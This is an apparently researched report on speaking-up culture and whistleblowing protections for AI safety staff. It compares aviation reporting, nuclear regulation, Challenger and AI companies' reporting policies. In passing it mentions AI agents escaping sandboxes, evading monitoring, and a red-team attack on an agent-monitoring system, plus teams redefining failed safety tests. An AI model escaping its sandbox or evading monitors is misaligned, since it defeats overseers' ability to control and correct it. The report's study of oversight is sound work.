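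A manager whose team brings useful, well-supported concerns may also become more open, while one who gets a stream of vague complaints may stop listening. Detert and Burris partly accounted for this by following shift managers for ten months and adjusting for how much they had spoken up before. The remaining effect of openness was small, but the adjustment may also have removed some of the effect openness had before the study began.

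Self-reports are a separate problem. If an engineer says that her manager is open, that she feels safe and that she often speaks up, her good mood could explain all three answers. Ratings by outsiders help, but outsiders rarely know about concerns that team members never raise. The randomised trials of leaders' behaviour deal with reverse causation better than any of these surveys, but not with the problem of self-reports.

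### Comfort and standards

Some managers worry that a team where nobody fears blame will stop trying hard. Edmondson anticipated this objection in 1999, explaining that psychological safety does not mean careless permissiveness or constant cheerfulness. She also distinguished it from closeness, since members of a close-knit group may avoid disagreeing with one another. Similarly, some of the software engineers who spoke to Widder and colleagues found it harder to object because their boss was pleasant.

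Her reply settles what the term means, but a manager who tries to create psychological safety could still create permissiveness by accident. Her evidence is somewhat reassuring. The managers who used the teams' work had no reason to reward a comfortable atmosphere, and they rated the work of psychologically safer teams more highly. High standards and openness went together in one hospital unit, where a nurse said the danger of the drugs was why she was never afraid to tell her manager about a mistake.

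Edmondson also accepted that discussing errors and asking for feedback take time, and may not be worthwhile in routine work with little to improve. Testing new AI models is rarely routine, so the time is more likely to be well spent. But a manager with nine days until a release will notice the hours spent on discussion before noticing any benefit, and may call the team undisciplined when it is doing what the company needs.

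## Records from aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and corporate fraud

Most of the field studies measured how safe people felt or how often they said they spoke up. Aviation and nuclear power have also kept records of actual reports for decades, and investigators have compared some of those records with what went wrong afterwards.

### How aviation collects reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

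The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from a pilots' association, quotes the FAA's own view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" such a scheme. In 1976 the FAA therefore had NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how it handles a report:

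1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in flying sends a report online or by post. A strip at the top of the form holds the person's name and address.
2. Two analysts with long experience in aviation screen the report within five working days.
3. If it describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
4. They combine reports of the same event and pick some for closer analysis. They may phone the reporter to clear up a detail.
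5. They return the name strip as proof of filing, remove anything else that could identify the reporter and destroy the original.
6. The record goes into a public database, and NASA publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

The phone call is possible because the system is confidential, not anonymous. If an engineer's only evidence is one odd log line, an investigator would probably need to ask the engineer questions before judging it, and may have nobody to ask if the report is unsigned. But in a confidential system, reporters have to trust the person who holds their names. NASA says ASRS has never revealed a reporter's identity.

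Reporting also brings limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was accidental and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot must have reported this one within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The deadline discourages people from waiting to see whether anyone else noticed.

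ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In February 2026 it received 8,846, though NASA says the monthly total is usually above 10,000. Airline and air taxi pilots sent more than half of the February reports, while controllers sent only 266. Over 50 years the system has collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to quick repairs. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one.

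NASA can't order repairs in response to reports sent to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them. Only about 7 percent of reports reached the public database in 2018, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

The number of reports doesn't measure safety either. ASRS reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. When they passed 100,000 again in 2023, NASA called the surge a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the return of normal flying could explain most of the rise, since the 2023 total was still slightly below the one for 2019.

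### Reports before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents. Her *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) sets out what the FAA could have known beforehand.

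Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots used their airlines' reporting programmes to file 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and other systems held more reports. Radar data going back to 2018 showed 348 encounters within 500 feet. Another system automatically flagged 874 risky events in the area in the three years to May 2025, but FAA reviewers, who had mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near-collision.

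Some controllers had also recommended specific changes. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group at the control tower proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, and it repeated the advice in later years. Members recalled that senior managers didn't tell them why the FAA hadn't followed it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the riskiest places on helicopter charts as "hotspots". The FAA refused, explaining that its charting rules reserved that word for hazards on the ground, but this explanation didn't address the danger.

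Fear was only part of the problem. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable reporting, and their own programme received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. Elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation, some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. More protection might have helped her, but the controllers needed somebody with authority over the route to consider their proposal. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026) quotes Homendy as saying of the missed reports that "the data was in their own systems."

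These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did to FAA staff, who had to watch the whole country. But the controllers had identified the location years earlier.

The NTSB also criticised the removal of a rule that, until 2023, required tower supervisors to log when and why they gave one controller both the helicopters and the planes. Homendy reported that the change probably made supervisors less likely to weigh the risk each time. One controller was handling both on the night of the accident, although enough staff were present to split the work. An AI company could require a similar written reason whenever someone restarts a test after an alert.

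### How nuclear regulators look for frightened staff

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects every plant to have a "safety conscious work environment". The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) defines this as one where employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC "without fear of retaliation". Its *Safety Conscious Work Environment* adds that plants should review concerns promptly, fix the problems and tell the person who raised the concern what happened. NRC rules prohibit retaliation, but the commission does not enforce its wider expectations for the work environment as a regulation.

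Punishing one person can affect everyone who sees it, which NRC (1996) called a "chilling effect" on other workers. A later NRC study of its own staff broadened the term to include inaction that leads people to conclude that managers don't want to hear concerns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* argues that the study shows the NRC has the same problem as some of the plants it inspects.

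The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, attributes severe safety problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to chilled workplaces, where workers are discouraged from raising concerns. These two notorious cases don't show how often a chilled workplace leads to danger.

The NRC suggests several comparisons a plant can make to check for problems. A worrying result from any of them could have another explanation, so the commission warns against relying on just one.

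| What the plant compares | What it may reveal | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that staff take to the NRC and concerns they raise internally | Whether staff trust the plant's own channels | One dispute that sends many people to the regulator |
| Anonymous concerns and all concerns | How much people fear retaliation | Frightened people stop reporting, which lowers the anonymous share |
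| Retaliation complaints to the NRC and internal ones | Whether managers notice and stop retaliation | Lawyers advise staff to go outside |
| Serious problems that staff find and those that outsiders or breakdowns reveal | Whether people look for problems | Some faults are hard to see from inside |
| New concerns and old unresolved ones | Whether the plant deals with what it hears | More people report, which may be good news |

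Plants can also use surveys run by outsiders, exit interviews, and appraisals in which staff rate how their managers respond to concerns. The NRC itself relied mainly on complaints and inspections, according to the 2005 guidance. It had considered standard warning signs and remedies that it could impose on a plant (NRC, 1997), but its advice was still voluntary in 2005.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can put pressure on a plant without proving that anyone broke a rule. In 2000, NRC investigators found staff at a research reactor called MURR reluctant to raise concerns for fear of retaliation. They identified no violation, but the commission asked the reactor's managers what they were doing about the reluctance. In another case, a contractor for the energy company PSEG fired Robert Scull, a security manager, after he raised concerns about staffing. A jury awarded him $400,000. According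 to Utility Dive, the NRC held PSEG responsible for its contractor's decision and gave it 30 days to explain how it would keep the firing from discouraging Scull's colleagues from raising concerns.

The guidance also suggests that senior managers review a dismissal before it happens. They would ask whether the person had raised a concern, whether anyone involved knew about it, and whether there is evidence that the concern led to the dismissal. They would also check whether the penalty matches earlier ones and whether the supervisor is in an unexplained hurry. If the dismissal is justified but colleagues might take it for retaliation, the company can delay it, explain the reason to the employee and talk to the rest of the staff. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they never got such an explanation in writing.

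All this is better evidence of what experienced regulators worry about than of what works. The NRC based its advice on inspections of troubled plants, reviews of successful ones and conversations with people in the industry. It acknowledged that following the advice might not improve a workplace unless managers did more. In 2005 it still saw weaknesses at every type of facility it regulated.

In March 2026, the commission approved changes that cut the resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). NRC (2026) says that the industry's good safety record justifies a leaner process and that oversight remains strong. But workers may have fewer chances to talk to an inspector, and until something fails, a plant's safety record may not show that its workers are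 afraid to speak up.

### How a deviation becomes normal

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from this and other disasters to AI. It draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used the term "normalisation of deviance" for how an organisation comes to accept a fault as normal because it has caused no visible harm.

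Even careful people can mistake a run of successes for proof of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching with a certain fault destroys the vehicle once in 50 flights on average. The chance that 25 flights in a row succeed is still about 60 percent. If the risk were only one in 1,000, that chance would be about 98 percent, so 25 successes favour the safer estimate by only about 1.6 to 1. But a team that has watched all 25 flights land can feel certain that the fault is harmless, and anyone who still objects can seem to be ignoring experience.

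Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers repeatedly warned that the risk of failure would rise if the shuttle flew in temperatures colder than its rockets were designed for. Knowledge of the danger was scattered among teams at NASA and its contractors, and pressure at both NASA and the rockets' manufacturer kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters need protected channels, standing in the organisation and power to affect decisions. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring had a channel but too little of that power.

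An organization can also lose a warning by changing how it measures the risk. The risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. An AI team could do the same by changing what counts as failing a safety test after a model fails one.

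Appointing an official critic has a poor record when people treat the role as a formality. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect on a team if the dissent wasn't sincere. They likewise warn against treating safety culture, in the sociologist Susan Silbey's phrase, "like an operating system to be installed". A company can copy another industry's training, slogans and hotline, but a junior engineer's objection will stop a launch only if leaders have accepted beforehand that it can.

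Their best example of such a commitment is the "error budget" that some technology companies use to limit how much downtime an online service may have. A team that uses up its budget has to delay new features. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review. An engineer who asks for a delay can point to a limit that leaders have already agreed to. Kroll and colleagues note that this works because leaders can see how reliability serves the business in the long run. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think outside regulation is needed.

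In the cases Kroll and colleagues studied, the people closest to a hazard often knew about it. The cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show how much rushing or discouraging bad news raises the risk of a bad outcome.

### Fraud and other wrongdoing

Most people who expose what an organisation deliberately hides are insiders. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and recorded 58 details about each. The cases came from 15 industries and were mostly American. Fraud was the most common wrongdoing, at 23 percent, followed by safety violations at 20 percent. At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. This may be because senior people see more, or because juniors who report don't become famous.

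Between 17 and 20 of the 30 suffered retaliation, and at least six lost their jobs unjustly. At least four received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 13 to 17 and helped the careers of five to nine. The ranges reflect gaps in the public record. People in less famous cases may have fared differently.

Beri and Baker found that the most common obstacle was the risk of losing status among the people around them, which at least 14 of the 30 people they studied faced. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were each slightly less common. The loss of status could be severe in a field as small as AI. Moral motives were far more common than financial ones, but this is weak evidence about the effect of rewards, since only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them.

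Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker don't conclude that anonymity is unimportant, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on a list of famous ones. Distress may also have kept some people from planning carefully. In a separate study they cite, half of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers had stress-related health problems.

One proposal for AI is a government office that accepts anonymous reports, protects the people who make them, and pays them a share of any fine. The proposed share is 10 to 30 percent, as US financial regulators pay, or more, because AI staff may give up very large salaries. The office would also need enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. One 2023 estimate was that 30 to 50 employees sort its tips, which would mean 500 to 800 tips a year each. Overloaded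 investigators could ignore many true reports, as prosecutors did in the Hamburg experiment.

Offering people a share of a fine doesn't encourage them to report the many AI risks that break no law. Where Beri and Baker could date the end of ongoing wrongdoing, it had typically lasted about three years, so a slow investigation could still stop some of the harm, but an engineer with nine days until a release needs an answer sooner. The advice service Beri and Baker propose would suit her better, because it would help people who aren't sure whether what they have seen is a violation.

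### What AI companies would need

Pilots report their mistakes to ASRS partly because the FAA can waive penalties for those who do. AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could suspend, and they usually fear their employer instead. A similar reporting system would offer them little unless AI companies also promised not to punish people for using it. PSEG had reason to take the NRC's letter seriously because the commission licenses nuclear plants. The 2024 proposal for government approval of the most capable AI models would give a regulator similar power over AI companies.

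A pilot who reports a bad approach path may be protecting her own life, and her airline could lose an aircraft and its reputation if it ignores her. People harmed by an AI model, by contrast, may have no connection with the company that built it.

Agreed procedures also help because they make errors easier to identify. The crew of Flight 514 went below a published minimum altitude, so anyone could see the error afterwards. But Homendy reported that the aviation industry had no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close, and the NTSB asked the FAA to create one. AI companies could similarly start by agreeing on a definition of when a model has left its test environment.

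The AI industry probably has enough small failures to learn from, such as the wiki takeover that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Sharing what happened is harder. Before the TWA crash, only one airline knew about the hazard on the approach to Dulles. An AI company that discovers a new way for agents to evade monitoring may likewise be the only one that knows, and may also worry that a detailed warning could reveal trade secrets.

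Lessons may also go out of date faster in AI. Airports and aircraft stay in use for decades, so a pilot can learn from a report filed years ago, while AI companies replace their models within months. But Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools automatically keep a history of every version, so changes are easier to trace than in many physical systems. They reject the idea that AI is too new to learn from older industries.

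Hiding the reporter's identity may be the hardest part to copy. Once NASA has removed the names from a report about a confusing runway sign, thousands of pilots could have written it. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and perhaps six people have seen a particular test. If a public report described an agent that escaped its sandbox by an unusual route, the company would recognise the incident, and the engineer's manager could probably guess who wrote it. An independent body could wait until several companies had reported something similar and then publish only the general method, but other companies would get the warning later.

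## What AI companies' reporting policies promise

Engineers at AI companies who report safety concerns have to rely mostly on a policy that their employer wrote and can change, and that outsiders often can't read. Pilots who report mistakes to NASA, by contrast, know in advance who will read the report and which penalties they might avoid.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on raising concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not done so by mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index grades nine AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Outsiders know about reporting at those three companies mainly from codes of conduct, answers to the institute's surveys, and safety frameworks, which set out how companies will manage severe risks. The index does not cover Microsoft, but *Evaluating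 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve companies, describes the company's reporting channels.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Concerns covered | Anonymous reports | Published figures on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes, with two-way messages | None |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Those breaches (an internal policy covers other wrongdoing) | Yes, through an outside provider | None |
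| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Breaches of law or of its safety framework, and other credible safety concerns | Yes, with technical protection | None |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | The same range, by its own account | Yes | None |
| Microsoft | Safety framework | Concerns about the framework and how Microsoft applies it | Yes | Annual statistics |
| xAI | Safety framework | Breaches of law or of the framework | Yes, with no technical protection specified | None |

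The entries for xAI are the least certain. The company answered the institute's survey in late 2025 but not in 2026, and SpaceX bought it between the two surveys.

### Who can report, and about what

OpenAI's policy protects employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Outside the European Union, it doesn't mention former employees, whereas Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they protect former employees. This matters because people often raise AI safety concerns as they leave a company, as Daniel Kokotajlo did.

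Anthropic's published policy covers a much narrower range of concerns than OpenAI's. An engineer who finds an odd log line may not know whether it indicates a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations, which would let her raise the issue without accusing anyone.

OpenAI's reporting policy invites concerns about almost anything, including gaps in its launch process and risks from new model capabilities. But the company's examples of misconduct include using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties without permission. Any company with valuable secrets needs rules like these. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for using "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. The policy names government bodies as outside recipients but gives no guidance on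 outside safety researchers, so employees can't tell from the policy when messaging a researcher becomes misconduct.

Companies can also claim broader protections in their survey answers than their policies provide. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, then added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Outside its appendix on European law, the policy mentions journalists mainly as people to whom staff must not leak information.

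### Who receives the report

OpenAI's 2024 policy offered the legal team as one of the main places to take a concern, with a dedicated email address. A company's lawyers have to protect the company, so if an engineer reports that a manager deleted a log and later sues over her dismissal, the legal team that took her report may also defend the company against her.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers have no duty to pass employees' complaints to the government. AIWI adds that OpenAI has not ruled out using attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret, to withhold its discussions of a report. An employee who claims retaliation might therefore never see the messages that would show whether it happened.

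In January 2026, OpenAI moved the central role in handling reports to its compliance team. AIWI, which had sent the company criticism of the earlier version, counted this among the main improvements but still could not tell how independent the team is from lawyers, HR and executives. Employees can still report misconduct to the legal team, and lawyers from the security department may lead an investigation. Meta told the institute that its compliance or legal department has primary responsibility for the whole reporting system.

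Some recipients other than lawyers also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release some models and also receives reports that the company has broken the policy governing those decisions, so Anthropic lets staff bypass the officer. Meta is developing a procedure under which all reports of severe AI risk would ultimately reach its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. These people may understand such a report better than anyone in compliance, but they may also have made the decision being criticised.

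### Reaching the board

At OpenAI, compliance staff and technical experts decide whether a safety concern should go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found no way for employees who disagree with the outcome to appeal or take the concern to the committee themselves.

OpenAI's review is also limited because reviewers may conclude that the right people have already decided with enough information, and the policy doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision itself. For example, two employees emailed executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives had the authority to decide and had read the warning, so a reviewer could have closed the case without asking whether their decision was sensible, though another reviewer might have judged that the executives lacked information.

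OpenAI warns staff that good-faith disagreements about safety may not end the way they want, and asks them to consider whether a decision they dislike came from sound reasoning and real debate. This is reasonable advice for ordinary disputes, since no company can reopen every decision, but it is less helpful to an employee who believes no real debate took place.

### Retaliation after the case closes

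The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks for explicitly banning retaliation, and gave xAI none. In its 2025 survey, the institute also asked companies about specific provisions, such as penalties for people who retaliate and a documented procedure for investigating complaints. Google DeepMind said it had both, and xAI said it had none of the provisions listed.

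No company earned points for monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation ends. OpenAI may contact the employee 30 to 45 days after closing some types of misconduct cases to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. That check could catch a sudden change of duties, but a poor annual review, a small equity grant or a missed promotion may come many months later, when the company is no longer checking.

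### How the index grades whistleblowing

The institute uses three whistleblowing indicators. The first, policy transparency, has three tiers: no disclosure, fragments of a policy, and a full public policy. Within the top tier, the institute distinguishes companies that make all the details accessible from those that publish results, such as the number of reports and what happened after them.

The second indicator, policy quality, is the average of scores in five areas, which together cover 29 items rated from 0 to 10. The items come from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, with some additions for AI.

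| Area | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who may use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The gaps between the top three companies are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although OpenAI says in its policy that staff can exchange messages anonymously through the Integrity Line. Full marks for that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6.

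OpenAI's score on another item makes its policy look better than it is. The company received full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, but its deadlines don't cover AI safety concerns.

A low score from the Future of Life Institute can also mean that the institute had little information, because it gives zero where it has none. A company can therefore raise its score by answering the institute's survey. Meta scored 2.2 in late 2025, when it had not answered the survey. After Meta answered, its score more than doubled, and its mark for AI safety rules rose from 0 to 8. Better rules may explain some of the increase, but Meta was still writing its procedure for AI risks.

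The companies' policies are weakest on checks of the reporting system itself, such as measuring outcomes, keeping secure records and hiring outside auditors. Only Meta scored anything in this area, and only for its training programme. The companies describe how staff can make a report in much more detail than how they would discover that the system had failed.

Reporting culture, the third indicator, has no numerical score. The institute collects evidence about past cases, restrictive contracts, leaks, departures over safety and how leaders treat dissent. Seven outside experts then grade each company on governance as a whole, which also includes its legal structure and mission. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

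The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the October dismissals or the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Google's case list includes a sales employee who said she lost her job for reporting a manager, but a judge dismissed all her claims. The institute knew of no public case of retaliation at Anthropic, which could mean that the company treats people well or that nobody it treated badly has gone public.

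### Meta's policy and its conduct

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta said she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and obtained an emergency ruling from an arbitrator that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. Future of Life Institute cites a British member of parliament who said she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had to keep to it.

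During the same period, Meta scored nearly as high as OpenAI for policy quality. Its policy bans retaliation, protects people who report in good faith and offers a channel run by an outside provider. A company can follow such a policy and still use a contract to stop a critic from speaking. The case against Wynn-Williams does not directly conflict with Meta's policy, because the policy covers reports about wrongdoing and she had published a book.

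Meta scored zero on whether its policy states that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety reports, but this was only one of 29 items. An employee deciding whether to speak up would probably give that item far more weight. She may never read the policy, but she has probably heard what happened to Wynn-Williams. The institute recommends that Meta bring its culture into line with its policy.

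Employees' contracts, as well as company policy, can affect what they may disclose. OpenAI, for example, says its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports to regulators.

### Promises in safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including commitment to a culture of speaking up. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90 percent. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75 percent, OpenAI scored 25 percent, and almost all the others scored 10 percent or less.

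These results differ greatly from the institute's, in which xAI did far worse than OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate, but OpenAI makes that promise in the policy itself. xAI scored high because its framework promises to protect staff who report breaches, but it gave the institute little detail about how the protection works. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that a company may not keep its written commitments. OpenAI's 25 percent therefore reflects only its framework, and is a poor guide to whether an engineer is safer reporting a concern there or at xAI.

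Companies also revise their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, including one to notify law enforcement. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could be involved in governing severe risks, while the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Neither change is about speaking up, but an engineer at Google DeepMind can learn less from the third version about which body could overrule her manager.

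The third version of Anthropic's framework, released in early 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long explanation of its reasons with the unexplained changes elsewhere. The revision may also have narrowed what staff can report, because Anthropic's published reporting policy covers breaches of the framework, and ignoring a commitment is no longer a breach once the company removes it. An employee can still object that Anthropic should have paused, but she would no longer be reporting a violation.

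### Publishing the policy and publishing results

In July 2025 AIWI began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign, supported by more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, sets out two levels of transparency beyond admitting that a policy exists.

To reach Level 1, a company publishes its policy, including who is protected, how investigations work, how long they take and how to appeal. To reach Level 2, it publishes evidence of how the system performs, which could include how many reports it received and resolved, how many were anonymous, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of those who made a report have since left.

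In AIWI's comparison of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral), only OpenAI reaches Level 1 and none reaches Level 2. The comparison doesn't count Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had no public policy when the Future of Life Institute prepared its late 2025 index, but said it would share more soon, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published a policy that December. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed it as the first from a major AI company that had not faced a scandal or pressure from a regulator.

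Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the policy and to have people inside and outside the company review it. AIWI considered this another first, but had no details of what Anthropic measures. The company has given METR some information about how staff use the channel. Publishing figures regularly would bring Anthropic to Level 2.

Large companies in other industries already publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines and face fewer major lawsuits. The study can't show that more reporting caused these outcomes, but it should reassure executives who fear that a high number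 would look bad.

AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, because a reporting policy contains no trade secrets. That is convincing for the policy itself, but publishing results needs more care at a small company, where even a brief summary could identify the person who made a report. The company could avoid this by combining several years of results or grouping them into broad categories.

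### Assessors as another route

The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored provides for an outside compliance review about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the procedures kept the risks low. Even this limited review depends on staff being candid. If the rules require a test before release and the reviewer finds a signed form, the test appears to have happened. Only someone on the team could tell the reviewer that the test used an older version of the model, or that a manager signed the form afterwards.

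*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, documents and staff, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

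Evaluators who interview staff, attend meetings and read internal messages can learn things that nobody has written down, including where employees see gaps in safety systems. Charnock and colleagues say this can be difficult for companies because staff may reveal concerns that they have not raised with management. The chance to do so is the main attraction for an employee who has given up on her manager.

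When an evaluator interviews employees, they also don't have to start the conversation themselves. Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, the company would be alerted if an employee started one without prior approval. If the evaluator asks everyone on a team the same questions, nobody stands out for having complained. Employees lose that protection if a manager chooses who is interviewed or a company representative sits in.

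Charnock and colleagues recognise that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see. An evaluator who hears no concerns, like a manager who hears none, therefore can't be sure that none exist. Evaluators who stay for months may earn more trust than those who visit for a week, which is a reason to use the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

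Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter and take serious or unresolved problems to the board or a similar body. If that fails, they recommend that the most serious problems eventually go to the government. This would have given the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives a way to reach the board without relying on the compliance team, but only if the evaluators made the employees' concern one of their own findings. The proposal concentrates on monitoring, security controls and whether models behave as intended, so weak monitoring would clearly qualify, but a complaint about a rushed launch might not.

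### What a policy audit cannot show

An auditor who has only the policy can check whether it includes an anonymous channel, a deadline and a ban on retaliation, but not whether staff know about the channel, trust it or use it. If 60 percent of employees knew about the channel and half of those trusted it, at most 30 percent would consider using it. The policy would still get the same score as one whose channel everybody knew about and trusted.

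An anonymous survey could measure whether staff know about and trust a company's reporting policy, and the company's records could show whether they use it. The institute suggests that at least 70 percent of staff should agree in such a survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its 2026 grading sheets mention no such survey at any of the companies.

An auditor also cannot see how small practical details discourage people from reporting concerns. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically received a notice when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing, even though offering such training would normally earn a company credit.

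## What the law protects

A company can't change a whistleblower statute the way it can change its own reporting policy. How well such a law protects AI staff depends largely on whether it covers reports of dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

Suppose the engineer has now seen an unreleased model leave its sandbox four times. She believes the model is too dangerous to release, her manager disagrees, and she knows of no law the company has broken. She tells a government official, and a month later the company dismisses her. Whether she has a claim depends on where she works, what her job is and what her employer has published about its safety rules.

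The United States has no general federal law that would protect her. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal statutes protect private-sector whistleblowers only in particular industries or on particular subjects. Railway workers, for example, are protected when they report a hazardous condition in good faith, even if it breaks no rule. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect the engineer if her employer is listed on a stock exchange, but only if her report concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the securities regulator's rules. A model leaving its sandbox is not fraud, but the company might commit fraud if it told investors that this never happened.

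### California

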